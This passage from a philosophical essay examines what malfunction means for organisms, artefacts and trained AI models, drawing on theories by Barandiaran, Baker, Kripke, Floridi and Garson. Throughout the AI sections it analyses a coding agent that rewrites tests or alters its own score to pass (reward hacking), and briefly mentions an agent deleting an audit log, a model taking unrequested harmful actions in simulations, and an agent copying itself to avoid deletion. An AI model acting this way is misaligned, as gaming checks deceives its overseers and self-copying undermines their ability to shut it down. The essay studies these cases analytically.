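They apply this to aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. The opening normally measures 3 to 4 square centimetres, and blood flow is hardly disturbed until the opening shrinks to about a third of that. The heart then has to push harder, and at 0.6 square centimetres the pressure in the heart can exceed the pressure in the aorta by 70 millimetres of mercury. But the heart wall thickens in response, which can keep blood output normal for years. On their account, the valve is structurally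 abnormal throughout that time but malfunctions only once the body can no longer fully compensate.

Barandiaran thinks the two-order definition is too narrow. If the coronary artery became so stiff that it carried only 200 millilitres a minute at rest, it would fail the first-order norm, but the definition would not count this as a malfunction. The definition also leaves out failures of regulation. If the nervous system never signalled the artery to widen, the animal might collapse while running away, but the nervous system would count as malfunctioning only if a higher system regulated it. Saborido and Moreno's medical version handles the stiff artery better because it doesn't require the part to meet the norms that apply at rest. It has the same problem when the nervous system sends no signal, since a failed regulator may not set off any reaction.

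He also thinks the definition is needlessly complicated. Its proponents needed a second set of norms because they treated function as all-or-nothing and regulation as a switch between separate states. But hormones, enzymes and heart rate mostly change by degrees, and people are rarely completely at rest or completely under stress. The second set is unnecessary if a single norm can allow for better and worse performance.

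### Barandiaran's alternative

Barandiaran starts with the quantities that must stay within certain limits for an organism to live, such as its temperature, oxygen level or energy reserve. The possible combinations of their values make up the organism's viability space, which has three regions. In the viable region, the organism will survive indefinitely if conditions stay as they are. In the precarious region, it will die unless something changes. In the terminal region, it is still alive but no change can save it.

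He then asks, for each point in the precarious region, what minimum change the organism needs to avoid death. Together, these changes form the normative field. A part functions properly if what it does goes in the direction the field requires, and fast enough.

Suppose a small animal uses 3 units of energy an hour and has 12 in reserve. As a first approximation, one can look just at how much energy its feeding process supplies:

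| Energy supplied per hour | How long the reserve lasts | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | Indefinitely | Functions properly |
| 2 | 12 hours | Subfunction: right direction, too little |
| 0 | 4 hours | Nonfunction: no effect |
| −1 (the process drains energy) | 3 hours | Malfunction: wrong direction |

Barandiaran states the norm as a rate of change, because an animal with plenty in reserve is doing nothing wrong if it is not eating at this moment. Let *E* be the reserve and *I* the present intake, which is below 3. If the intake rises steadily by *r* units per hour every hour, it will reach 3 after (3 − *I*)/*r* hours. The average shortfall until then is (3 − *I*)/2, so the animal uses up (3 − *I*)²/(2*r*) of its reserve. It survives only if

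*r* > (3 − *I*)²/(2*E*).

An animal that is eating nothing and has 12 units left must raise its intake by more than 0.375 units an hour, every hour. With 3 units left, the figure is 1.5. On this stricter version, an intake that rises too slowly is a subfunction, one that stays at zero is a nonfunction, and one that falls is a malfunction. A process that acts at random also malfunctions, because its effects don't follow the normative field.

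The same theory therefore accounts for both failures of degree and failures of direction. Although −1 and 2 lie on the same scale, the two failures are distinct because they respond differently to the same treatment. If the feeding process supplies 2 units, making it work twice as hard gives the animal 4 and saves its life. If the process drains 1 unit, making it work twice as hard drains 2, and the animal dies sooner.

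In Barandiaran's terms, a coronary artery that widens too little is subfunctional, and one that doesn't widen at all is nonfunctional. An artery malfunctions only if it narrows when it ought to widen or changes width at random. Most of what counts as malfunction under the two-order definition is therefore subfunctional or nonfunctional in his terms.

The normative field alone doesn't identify the faulty part. If a cell has too little food inside it, its uptake channels may be slow, or it may be failing to swim towards food. Barandiaran proposes working backwards by changing each part in a model, within its physical limits, to find which change would meet the need. If the channels turned out to be blocked because they lacked an enzyme that normally clears them, the search would move on to the enzyme.

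This method can also miss a fault when another part compensates for it. When one kidney is damaged, the other can filter enough blood to meet the body's need. But Barandiaran points out that the extra work gradually scars the healthy kidney, which shows that the body depends on having two. This argument would not work if the compensation did no harm, and Saborido and Moreno say that in such a case there is no longer a malfunction.

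Barandiaran concedes that modelling the whole viability space of a real organism may not be feasible. His proposal is better supported as an account of what malfunction is than as a way of diagnosing it. It also ties every norm to survival, so it needs the same extension as other organisational theories to cover the salmon's reproductive organs.

### Working parts in the wrong surroundings

Before the industrial revolution, most peppered moths in England were white with black spots, which hid them on lichen-covered trees. Factory smoke then killed the lichens and exposed the dark bark. Cofnas observes that the moths' wings developed exactly as before but no longer hid them. He calls this a mismatch, a change in the environment that stops a trait from producing the effect it was selected for.

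To judge whether a part is malfunctioning, it makes more sense to ask what would happen if the organism returned to its old surroundings. The moth would be hidden again, but a mouse with faulty leptin receptors would go on overeating. If we asked only whether a part can now do what selection favoured it for, we would have to say the moth's wings were malfunctioning. Some environments also do lasting damage. Thalidomide in the womb can stop arms and hands from developing properly, and no later change of surroundings restores them.

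A mismatch is not necessarily bad. A mouse's ability to escape from cats never produces its effect where there are no cats, but the mouse is better off there.

Matthewson and Griffiths (2017), in *Biological Criteria of Disease*, argue that biology recognises four ways in which things can go wrong for an organism. Veit gives their examples:

- *A mechanism fails*, as in the mice with faulty leptin receptors.
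- *The environment is one the mechanism did not evolve for.* Male glow-worms cannot find mates near brightly lit houses, although their way of searching works as it always did.
- *The environment is harsh but familiar.* A monkey flower on poor ground flowers early and makes few seeds, which is the best it can do there.
- *A good bet turns out badly.* A water flea whose mother met many predators grows defensive spikes, which are costly and useless if the predators have gone.

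Only the first of these is a malfunction on the selected-effects account. The philosopher Peter Schwartz objected that disease requires something to be wrong *with* the organism, not just something to go wrong *for* it, and he accepted only mechanism failure as necessary for disease. Veit replies that biologists make all four judgements without consulting human values. This supports the claim that the four failures are objective, but it doesn't show that they are all diseases. Matthewson and Griffiths don't count every such failure as a disease, because then any animal that ate slightly less than usual would be ill.

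In *The Developmental Plasticity Challenge to Wakefield's View*, Garson uses the water flea to challenge Wakefield's view that a disorder requires a dysfunction. A fetus or child may adopt a strategy that suits its early surroundings, then grow up somewhere different, where the strategy does harm. Garson argues that some mental disorders might arise this way, without any dysfunction. Wakefield could deny that such conditions are disorders, but they may cause as much suffering as those that involve a broken mechanism.

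Many of the children conceived during the Dutch famine of 1944–45 later developed obesity, diabetes or heart disease. One hypothesis is that their metabolism had developed to suit a life of scarcity. If so, it did what selection favoured, and on the selected-effects account it did not malfunction. Barandiaran's theory seems to imply that it did. Once stored fat threatens a person's survival, a process that keeps storing more works against the normative field, even if it would have helped her in another famine.

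## The view that a machine can fail only by its makers' and users' norms

On one view, an AI system can fail the people who make and use it, but it has no standard of its own. It has a function for the same reason a screwdriver does, which is that somebody made it to do something. A heart, by contrast, may have a function because of what natural selection favoured, or because the rest of the body depends on it. One argument for this view starts from artefacts, the things people make for a purpose, and another starts from what organisms must do to stay alive.

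### What a machine is for

Philosophers usually explain what an organ is for without mentioning anyone's intentions. Preston points out in *The Case of the Recalcitrant Prototype* that they commonly assume an artefact's function does depend on intentions, though it is hard to show that any particular person's intentions are necessary. In *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, Koslicki describes accounts on which an artefact is whatever its original author intended it to be.

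Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, defines a malfunction as a failure to perform an artefact's intended function, provided that:

- it is physically possible to perform that function;
- a competent operator is trying to use the artefact for it;
- the operator is using the artefact in conditions for which its designer intended it.

If a driver presses the brake pedal and the car keeps its speed, the brakes have malfunctioned. A car that will not start because it is out of petrol has not malfunctioned, and neither has a computer that does nothing useful for a two-year-old. Perpetual-motion machines never malfunction, because no machine could do what their inventors wanted.

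By this definition, whether the CoinRun agent malfunctioned when it ran past the coin depends on what its designers intended. If they built it only for levels with the coin at the right-hand end, the researchers who moved the coin were using it outside its intended conditions.

Baker thinks malfunctions depend on what people intend but are as real as debts, and not only a way of talking. Nobody could be in debt in a world without beliefs and intentions, but a debtor in this world really does owe the money.

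An artefact can also be faulty before anything goes wrong. Toyoshima and Jansen's *Malfunctioning Artifacts* describes Jansen's earlier distinction between having a malfunction and malfunctioning. A parked car with a fuel-soaked ignition plug has a malfunction because it wouldn't start if someone tried, but it is malfunctioning only when someone does try. Toyoshima and Jansen leave software aside, but the distinction also applies to the invented agent that deletes the audit log, which has a malfunction even in a week when no job touches the log.

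### Why the physical machine does not settle what counts as a breakdown

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing distinguished two kinds of computer error. In an error of functioning, a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave differently from how its designers intended. In an error of conclusion, the machine produces a false statement, which can happen even if every part works perfectly. Errors of conclusion are possible only because people attach meaning to the output. For example, a machine that typed "0 = 1" all day would be making an error of conclusion only because readers interpret those marks as arithmetic.

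Both kinds of error depend on people, who supply the design in one case and the meaning in the other. But the agent that rewrites the tests fits neither description well. Its hardware has not failed, and if it reports that the tests now pass, its report is true. The error is in its action, and people must also supply a purpose for that action to count as wrong.

The American philosopher Saul Kripke argued in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that even an error of functioning is not a fact about the machine alone. He was discussing an invented operation, "quaddition", which he defined as

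*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Quaddition gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. If a calculator has only ever worked with numbers below 57, its past outputs fit both functions equally well. If it now gives 5 for 68 and 57, it could be a broken adding machine or a working quadding machine. More outputs won't settle which it is, because a machine produces only finitely many before it wears out, and any of them might result from a fault.

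Opening the calculator doesn't settle whether it is malfunctioning either. An engineer might find a melted wire, but Kripke observed that a programmer could have intended to make use of wires melting, so that "a machine that is 'malfunctioning' for me is behaving perfectly for him". Manganini gives a commercial example in *Bias and Miscomputation*. If a manufacturer builds phones to lose some of their abilities early so that customers will replace them, a phone that does so is working as its designer intended.

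Kripke's point shows that the machine's present physical state cannot be the only source of the standard, but not that the designer must be the source. Some philosophers appeal instead to an artefact's history, and say that its function is the effect that led people to keep reproducing it, whatever its designer intended. Manganini reports such a claim about high-heeled shoes, that their function is to restrict the women who wear them.

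She also points out that Kripke's argument applies to designers' intentions. He doubted that any fact about a person's mind settles whether she means addition or quaddition by "+". A designer's written specification consists of such symbols, so if Kripke is right, the designer's intentions cannot fix what it requires. Manganini therefore prefers a theory by Buda and Primiero, in which a computer system's function depends on how far its designers, developers, users and others converge in how they use it.

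One of her examples is a pair of traffic lights at a crossroads, with the specification

□ (North = red ∨ East = red),

which requires at least one light to be red at all times. A small hardware fault keeps one light red for a few seconds too long, so both are briefly red together. The designer, who was thinking only of vehicles, regards this as a glitch. Pedestrians start to use the pause to cross, then come to rely on it, and eventually the designer may write it into the specification. The lights behave in the same way throughout, while the pause changes from a fault into part of their function.

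### Dysfunction and misfunction in software

In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) apply the argument from artefacts to computer programs. They distinguish a type, such as a model of camera, from its tokens, the individual cameras. In their narrow sense of the word, a token "dysfunctions" if it does its job less reliably or effectively than one can justifiably expect of its type. A starter motor with missing teeth dysfunctions because it sometimes fails to start the car, and so does a cracked windscreen wiper that leaves streaks.

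An artefact misfunctions if it can do its job but also has an avoidable harmful side effect. One model of film camera took good pictures but could overheat and burn the photographer. Every petrol car pollutes, but people don't call a car faulty for that because the pollution is unavoidable. Floridi and colleagues expect this to change if clean cars become as cheap and convenient as petrol ones.

Floridi and colleagues treat the requirement that a camera not burn anyone as a constraint on how it does its job, not as part of its function. Including such requirements in the function would turn every misfunction into a dysfunction. They argue that a description of the function would then never end, since a camera also shouldn't give off smoke, smell bad or interfere with other appliances. Unstated preferences caused the same difficulty for Carlsmith's definition of misalignment.

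A whole type can misfunction, as when one kind of oven had no adequate heat shield underneath and normal use scorched the kitchen floor. But Floridi and colleagues do not say that a type dysfunctions. If every pen of a certain model writes badly, each pen still writes as well as one can expect of that model, and the fault is in the design.

They then argue that software cannot dysfunction at all. All copies of a program contain the same instructions, so no copy can be less reliable than the others unless the hardware fails or another program, such as the compiler that translates the code for the machine, is faulty. Suppose a programmer wants to calculate *x* × *y* and accidentally writes *x* + *y*. Every copy will correctly add the two numbers. They say such software "works correctly for the unintended design" and attribute the mistake to the programmer.

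Copies of a program cannot misfunction either, because no normal copy exists to compare them with. In 2008, an update to the online game *EVE Online* used a file with the same name as one that Windows needs at startup, and thousands of computers would not start. Every copy of the update had this fault. Software can misfunction only as a type, when it has a bad side effect that a comparable program lacks or could lack. Floridi and colleagues imagine a word processor that, unlike a rival program, restarts whenever someone switches to a right-to-left language and indents the text. They doubt that even this is a genuine misfunction, because such a side effect always comes from an error in the design or specification.

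Much of this conclusion follows from the choice of comparison group. A program that adds instead of multiplying does as well as its copies but far worse than other multiplication programs. Floridi and colleagues accept this wider comparison for cameras, saying that a model that took no pictures could count as dysfunctional compared with cameras in general. Kingma raised a similar problem for Boorse's reference classes. The argument is sound if the question is whether one copy of a program can be worse than another, but the programmer with the failing tests has no reason to compare her agent only with copies of itself.

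The distinction between dysfunction and misfunction still helps sort AI failures. In the AI Security Institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra sometimes completed unrequested harmful actions, while GPT-5.5 never did. If the two models are comparable products, this looks like a misfunction of the type. But Astra did so in fewer than a third of runs, which may be too few for a definition that requires tokens of the type to "typically" have the side effect. The agent that rewrites tests does not fit this pattern, because it hasn't done its job at all.

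### When nobody wrote the specification

Copies of a language model have the same weights, so they assign the same probabilities to each possible action. Two copies may act differently because the software samples from those probabilities, but they are equally reliable. To this extent, the argument about copies applies to learned systems too.

The claim that every fault is somebody's design error is harder to extend to trained models. Somebody typed the plus sign in the faulty multiplication program, but when a model rewrites tests, it isn't following an instruction that anyone typed. Judging a model against its actual design, which is just the numbers training produced, would make everything it does correct.

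In *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025) divide a machine-learning system into the training data, the training program and the learned model. The training program is ordinary software with a specification, but the learned model has no specification because its behaviour results from running that program on the data.

They count mistakes in the data or the training program as design errors of the whole system. But a learned model can also give wrong answers when nobody has made such a mistake. In the usual statistical picture, the correct answer *Y* for an input *X* is

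*Y* = *F*(*X*) + ε,

where *F* is the pattern that the model should learn and ε is the effect of everything the input leaves out. Training produces only an approximation of *F*, and even a model that learned *F* exactly would sometimes be wrong because of ε. So an individual wrong answer need not come from anyone's design error.

A model can also be right for bad reasons. Manganini describes a well-known classifier that had learned to distinguish wolves from dogs by the background, because wolves in its training pictures often stood in snow. She calls this an error of justification, even when the answer is correct. The standard is still a human one, since it depends on what people accept as a good reason for calling an animal a wolf. A CoinRun agent that reaches the coin only because the coin is at the end of the level makes much the same error.

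A learned model has no specification that its designers could edit, so they cannot directly forbid a behaviour and can only make it less likely by changing the data, the architecture or the training. Manganini and her co-authors therefore judge the system by what its designers and users want from it, though designers and users can want different things. When they asked Microsoft's Bing Image Creator for a person holding a spoon or a fork, it produced realistic photographs. When they asked for a person holding a knife, it produced cartoon characters holding wooden spoons. Adding "in the kitchen" to the prompt made the images realistic again.

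They suggest that a safeguard against violent or racially biased pictures caused the change, though they inferred this from the pictures alone. If they are right, the tomato served one of the developer's purposes, even though the user had asked for a person with a knife. They count the picture as an error by both the user's and the developer's standards, because it was also less accurate than the developer wanted.

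A critic could object that developers cannot give a model a function if they don't understand how it works. Manganini reports an argument like this by the philosopher Hurshman, who infers that such models can have functions only through something like evolution. Manganini answers that not all machine-learning systems are opaque. A defender of makers' norms could add that doctors used ether to make patients unconscious without knowing how it worked, and that their purpose was enough to determine whether a dose succeeded or failed.

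The argument from artefacts therefore still works without a full specification, but its conclusion is weaker. People's purposes can still supply the standard, although a particular failure may not be anyone's mistake. Those purposes are also less complete than a specification, so a machine will sometimes behave in ways that nobody had a view about beforehand.

### What a machine has at stake

The organisational account in biology holds that norms exist because a living thing, unlike a rock, must keep acting to continue existing. This argument from organisms does not depend on how people design things.

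A trained model on a disk is more like the rock. It stays as it is if nobody runs it, and answering questions correctly does nothing to preserve it. Running it takes electricity and working chips, but a company supplies both. The company may delete the model if it gives bad answers for a year, but nothing inside the model depended on the answers being good.

Barandiaran calls an organism's functions intrinsic because they arise from its own organisation. An artefact's functions are extrinsic because they depend on the people who design, use, repair and evaluate it. Similarly, the European Space Agency may use a planet's orbit to direct a spacecraft towards a comet, but that purpose is the agency's, not the planet's.

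Canguilhem drew a similar contrast in *Machine and Organism* (1952). People build, monitor, adjust and repair machines, whereas organisms do most of this for themselves, so a machine's norms come from its maker. He also thought that machines have no pathology, because no machine could respond to damage by establishing a new way of living, as Goldstein's brain-injured patients did.

Barandiaran concedes in a footnote that the line between intrinsic and extrinsic functions may blur. He suggests, without developing the idea, that artefacts might have intrinsic functions as parts of a wider form of life that includes both people and technology. A power station's control system, for example, helps to sustain the town that maintains it. But the norms would then belong to the town and its technology together, which would not show that the control system has norms of its own.

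An AI agent could also become more like an organism. If it copied itself to another computer to avoid deletion, it would be acting to stay in existence, but a stored file doesn't need to act until somebody tries to delete it. An agent that had to earn money for its servers and repair its own software, and that stopped running whenever it failed, would be a harder case for the argument from organisms. It would still depend on people to make its chips, much as a tapeworm depends on its host. The argument gives a reason to deny norms of their own only to machines that people keep running.

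Even for present models, the argument will persuade only someone who thinks norms come from self-maintenance. The selected-effects account bases functions on history instead, so an artefact with the right kind of history might have norms even with nothing at stake.

### The same behaviour under different purposes

If all of a machine's norms come from people, misalignment is always a relation between a system and human purposes. Suppose a security team trains an agent to rewrite failing tests instead of fixing the bugs, to find out whether a company's safeguards will catch it. A programmer who wants her bugs fixed has an identical copy. Her copy is misaligned and the team's is aligned, although both would do exactly the same thing on any job. The team's agent would fail if it started fixing the bugs.

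On this view, nobody can establish misalignment by examining a model alone. A researcher who understood every number in the model could predict that it would rewrite the tests, but to call that misalignment she would also have to know what its makers and users wanted. Misalignment could begin or end without any change in the model, just as a library book becomes overdue without any change in the book.

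On this view, developers can't remove misalignment by announcing that they wanted the bad behaviour all along. A purpose they invent afterwards doesn't change what they intended when they built the system, and the system may still fail by its users' purposes. Großmann's advice to set the target in advance deals with the same trick.

A property defined by its relation to human purposes can still have a definite physical basis. Whether a mushroom is poisonous depends on which animal eats it, since one that kills people may be harmless to slugs, but chemists can still identify the toxin. Misaligned models might similarly share some internal feature, and researchers could look for it without assuming that the models have norms of their own.

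### Behaviour that nobody intended

The most serious difficulty for this view is stable, goal-like behaviour that nobody wanted, such as that of the agent that tries one exploit after another when it cannot edit the test file. On this view, only the programmer's norms apply, and by those norms the agent has simply failed to fix the bug. That description also fits an agent that makes random edits. It leaves out that the first agent keeps finding new ways to reach the same result, which is what the programmer most needs to know before she gives it another job.

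A defender can reply that this confuses describing a system with holding it to a standard. Philosophers of technology distinguish what an artefact is supposed to do from the causal role it actually has. An engineer can say that the agent makes tests pass by any available means, and predict its next move, without claiming that it ought to make them pass. Carlsmith uses goals to predict behaviour, which requires only this kind of description.

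This reply is good enough for most practical purposes, but an unsuccessful exploit is harder for it to explain. Suppose the agent tries to rewrite a test but makes a typing error that leaves the file unreadable, then notices that the tests still fail, corrects the error and gets them to pass. For the programmer, the typing error was no worse than the successful exploit, and it might have alerted her to the tampering. Yet it is natural to say that the agent made a mistake and corrected it, and the standard for that mistake does not come from any person's purpose.

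A defender of this view can treat the agent's corrections as further behaviour. A ball pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back to the bottom, and nobody thinks it made a mistake by being higher up. The agent's corrections are far more varied than the ball's movements, but variety alone does not turn a tendency into a norm. Someone who thinks the agent did make a mistake needs another source for the standard it failed to meet, and the obvious candidate is the training that rewarded it for passing tests.

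## The view that training gives a system norms of its own

On the selected-effects account, hearts have the function of pumping because natural selection favoured hearts that pumped. Training also keeps what works, because it adjusts a model's weights to reduce error or raise reward. A mechanism inside the model may therefore exist because of something it did during training. If that gives the mechanism a function, it can fail at that function regardless of what the model's makers want. The agent that leaves the test file unreadable would then have made a mistake by a standard that came from its training.

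In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue this way about language models. They hold that the function of an arrangement of weights depends on how it helped to reduce the loss. The weights are the model's adjustable numbers, and the loss measures its errors in training. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that mutations are random, whereas training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. They don't think this matters, since evolution and training both create "a clear sense of a goal" and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

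Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, apply the idea to single internal states. Researchers had found a pattern of activity in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages, and to pictures of it. When they forced that activity to ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz point out that if a state has the function of representing one thing, activating it for something else is an error. If training gave this state the function of representing the bridge, its activation during a question about the model's physical form was an error, even though the researchers caused it on purpose.

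### Selection without reproduction

The traditional selected-effects account gives functions only to things that reproduce or are copied, and the weights in a network do not reproduce. Garson (2016) drops this requirement in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*. He defines a trait's function as the activity that contributed to its differential reproduction or differential retention within a population. Differential retention means that one thing lasts longer than another because of what it does.

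Garson's main example is the visual cortex of kittens. If a kitten has one eye covered from birth, most neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye. The connections from the open eye must have driven out those from the covered eye. Lack of use alone can't explain the change, because a kitten with both eyes covered keeps the usual number of neurons that respond to both. The surviving connections never reproduced, but he says they acquired the new function of carrying visual information to the rest of the brain, because they survived by carrying it.

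Garson argues that anyone who accepts the traditional account should accept this extension. The traditional account is attractive because it separates functions from lucky accidents, explains why a trait exists, and allows a trait to have a function it cannot perform. An account that includes retention without reproduction does the same, so he considers it arbitrary to require copying.

Critics replied that the extended theory implies that rocks have functions. On a beach, soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, but nobody thinks that a hard rock malfunctions if it erodes. Garson answered that selection requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, and that scattered rocks are not such a population. Karen Neander then imagined a pile of rocks that meets this condition because the hard ones grind down the soft ones. Garson added that each member of a population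 must interact with many others, and critics proposed rocks in a tumbler. In a later paper, Garson concedes that the added condition does not exclude such cases and that one critic's objection calls for a substantial revision of his theory. It is therefore unsettled which sorting processes create functions, and this matters for training, which is not an obvious case of selection.

### Whether gradient descent selects anything

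Gradient descent is the usual method of training a network. At each step it changes every weight *w* according to the rule

*w*_new = *w*_old − η ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where *L* is the loss, ∂*L*/∂*w* is how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases, and η is a small step size. There is only one network, and every step adjusts it slightly. No rival network loses out.

Garson thinks that Hebbian learning, a process in the brain rather similar to gradient descent, can amplify existing functions but not create new ones. By Hebb's rule, a connection strengthens when one neuron often activates another, and he thinks this selects nothing. A critic could say the same of gradient descent, because there seem to be no variants to choose between. Goldstein and Levinstein's point about random mutation would not answer this objection, since it concerns whether the variation has a direction.

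One possible population is the set of things the model might do. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded attempts more likely and, because probabilities add up to one, other attempts less likely, much as the kitten's open eye gained connections at the expense of the covered one. Garson counts trial-and-error learning as selection for this reason. An animal tries running, jumping and pulling a lever, and when the lever brings food, it comes to pull the lever more often than it runs or jumps.

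Suppose a coding agent has only two options, honest work and tampering with the tests, and that it tampers with probability *p*. Let *R*_t and *R*_h be the average rewards for tampering and for honest work. A simple form of reinforcement learning then changes the agent's tendency to tamper in proportion to

*p*(1 − *p*)(*R*_t − *R*_h).

Biologists use the same kind of expression, with growth rates in place of rewards, for the rate at which one strain of bacteria replaces another. On an easy job, where honest work always passes the tests, both rewards are 1 and training pushes the agent towards neither option. On a hard job, where honest work passes 30% of the time and tampering always passes, an agent that tampers in 10% of its attempts gets a push towards tampering of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.063. In this example, training reinforces tampering only because of what it achieves on jobs the agent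 often can't do honestly.

Training a model to predict the next word fits the theory less well. The training program compares the model's prediction with the word that actually came next and makes that word more likely, rather than rewarding words the model has tried out. This is closer to imitation, and Garson notes that an animal can learn by imitating another without anything like selection.

There is some evidence, though, that mechanisms compete inside a single network. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic used on clock faces. At first it memorised its examples, so it got all of them right but did badly on new sums. After 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method, and it then lost the parts that stored the memorised answers. If the general method lasted because it worked better, this looks like differential retention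 within one network.

The philosopher Brandon Conley thinks that functions can arise in brains without Garson's extension. He relies on Millikan's idea that a mechanism with a function of its own can give derived functions to what it produces. The brain's pruning of connections evolved because it was useful, so the connections that remain derive their functions from it. A trained model's functions would derive from human purposes, because the mechanism that produces the model is a program people wrote for a reason. If they wrote it to produce agents that fix bugs, those agents would have the derived function of fixing bugs, even if the rewards had favoured tampering.

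On Garson's theory, the rewards given in training would determine a system's functions. He accepts that minds take part in some selection processes, such as an animal's choice of a mate, but holds that the resulting functions still depend on what the process favoured and not on what anyone now wants. However, he offers the theory as an account of biological function and says that failing to cover artefacts would not count against it. He has not defended extending it to trained models.

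### From next words to the world

Even if training gives a language model functions, those functions might concern only words. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish the model's proximate function, predicting the next word or part of a word, from its ultimate functions, the broader things it achieves by predicting. A model can predict likely words perfectly and still write something false. For a false sentence to be a failure, the model needs an ultimate function that depends on how things are in the world.

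Coelho Mollo and Millière think that human feedback can give a model a norm of its own. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and people rank them by criteria that usually include honesty or truthfulness. Developers train a second model to predict these rankings, then use its predictions as the reward for the first model. Since the rankings depend partly on whether the answers are true, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this training gives the first model the function of producing true statements. It can have this function even if it often fails. Similarly, prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed attack, but these reactions are still errors.

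They also suggest that a prompt can set a temporary standard of this kind. Suppose a prompt pairs a few colour names with their amounts of red, green and blue, then asks for the numbers for cyan. The right answer depends on the colour itself.

In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin doubted that language models' outputs could be meaningful, because next-word prediction concerns only relations between words. He has since modified his position. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, agrees that this training alone is not enough to make the outputs meaningful. He imagines a sophisticated artificial language whose words refer to nothing. A model trained on it could still learn to predict text very well, so prediction can succeed without any function directed at the world.

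But most real text is about something, and facts about its subject can help predict it. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could tell from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they altered this activity, the model began to predict moves that were illegal on the real board. The model had apparently learned to track the board because this helped it predict moves. If so, training for a proximate function can produce states with a further function, provided that training counts as selection at all.

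Grindrod also thinks it would be odd if human feedback made the difference, because it is a relatively marginal part of training and models were already impressive without it. This shows that human feedback isn't what makes the models impressive. But a theory of function is about what selection favoured, and a little selection can give an old ability a new use. A better reason for doubt is that people can only reward answers they believe to be true, so a convincing falsehood may rank as high as the truth. Training could therefore have given the model the function of convincing people.

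Grindrod thinks that language models use words meaningfully, but he attributes this to the language people already speak. On his account, a model that uses "Birmingham" for the wrong city breaks a norm of English, whatever its training favoured.

This dispute matters less for coding agents, because whether tests pass depends on files and programs. Rewarding an agent for passing tests therefore favours effects outside its own text.

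### One agent judged by two standards

Suppose, as people usually presume in cases of reward hacking, that a developer rewarded a coding agent for passing tests and that some of the rewarded attempts had rewritten them. Suppose also that training thereby gave the agent the function of getting tests to pass. The agent then faces two standards:

| What the agent does | By the standard from training | By the designers' standard |
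|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug, and the tests pass | Works | Works |
| Rewrites the tests, and they pass | Works | Fails |
| Makes a typing error while rewriting the tests and leaves the file unreadable | Malfunctions | Fails |
| Leaves the tests alone and reports that it could not find the bug | Malfunctions | Fails, but less badly than by tampering |

This explains why it seems natural to say that the agent with the typing error made a mistake. It also means that the same change can make an agent better by one standard and worse by the other. An agent that used to rewrite tests and now admits failure is more useful to its designers, but it no longer does what training favoured.

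Seedless grapes are a similar case. A vine that makes no seeds fails at something natural selection favoured, but growers prefer it for that reason and propagate it by cuttings. After enough of this selection, the lack of seeds may count as having a function too. In the same way, if the developer retrained the agent and penalised tampering, the standard from training would gradually move towards her own. A misaligned standard can therefore be corrected, but only by more training, because announcing a different intention would not change the agent's training history.

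Partway through this retraining, the agent might have two conflicting functions. Garson accepts such conflicts in biology. The brain's reward system may have evolved to make people pursue food and sex, and a person's own learning may then give it the function of pursuing cocaine instead. Fagerberg considers such conflicts a reason to reject the extended theory, but Garson replies that the traditional theory also implies them. In water striders, for example, selection between individuals may favour sexual aggression while selection between groups works against it. His reply fairly defends the extended theory against the traditional one, but a developer who asked whether her half-retrained agent was working properly would still get two answers.

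This view also gives a different account of the security team that wants an agent to rewrite tests and the programmer who wants an identical copy to fix her bugs. By the norms of makers and users, the team's copy works and hers fails, but the standard from training applies the same norm to both copies because they come from the same training run. To discover that norm, a researcher would still need the training records as well as the model's numbers, because two models with identical numbers could have different functions if their training runs used different rewards.

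The two standards could also be used to define misalignment as meeting the standard from training while failing the designers' standard. An incompetent system fails both. This definition would support the view that misalignment is a distinct kind of failure, without requiring anyone to know what the system is trying to do.

But the hostile answers that some models give after fine-tuning on insecure code don't fit this definition well, because training did not favour hostility for its effects. The hostility may be a side effect of learning to write insecure code, as the sound of a heartbeat is a side effect of pumping blood. If earlier training had given the model the function of answering helpfully, the hostile answers would instead be a malfunction caused by later training. In either case the answers would be misaligned, even though no training favoured them.

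### Passing tests, earning reward or seeming helpful

The table is based on the assumption that the agent's function is to get tests to pass. The same training history might equally support the claim that its function is to earn reward or to seem helpful to whoever checks the work.

Philosophers often illustrate this difficulty with a frog that shoots out its tongue at small dark moving things, most of which have been flies in the past. Grindrod describes the frog as having the function of catching flies, so when it snaps at a speck of dirt, it has mistaken the dirt for a fly. Goldstein and Levinstein report Neander's view that when toads behave this way, their perceptual state represents something small, dark and moving. On that view, a toad that snaps at a moving speck of dirt has represented it correctly but gets nothing to eat. Both descriptions fit the history of selection equally well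 for as long as small dark moving things were flies.

In the agent's training, tests that passed, high rewards and satisfied reviewers may likewise have gone together. The descriptions disagree only when these come apart:

| New situation | Passing tests | Earning reward | Seeming helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests pass and the reviewer is pleased, but a fault in the scoring program gives no reward | Works | Fails | Works |
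| The agent changes its own score, and the reviewer sees that the tests still fail | Fails | Works | Fails |
| The tests pass and earn a reward, but the reviewer notices the tampering | Works | Works | Fails |

If the behaviour's function is whatever caused it to persist, that function might seem to be earning reward rather than passing the tests. Training would have reinforced the behaviour if it had earned reward without passing the tests, but not if it had passed the tests without earning reward. Garson says that when an animal has learned to pull a lever for food, the function of its behaviour is to produce the reward.

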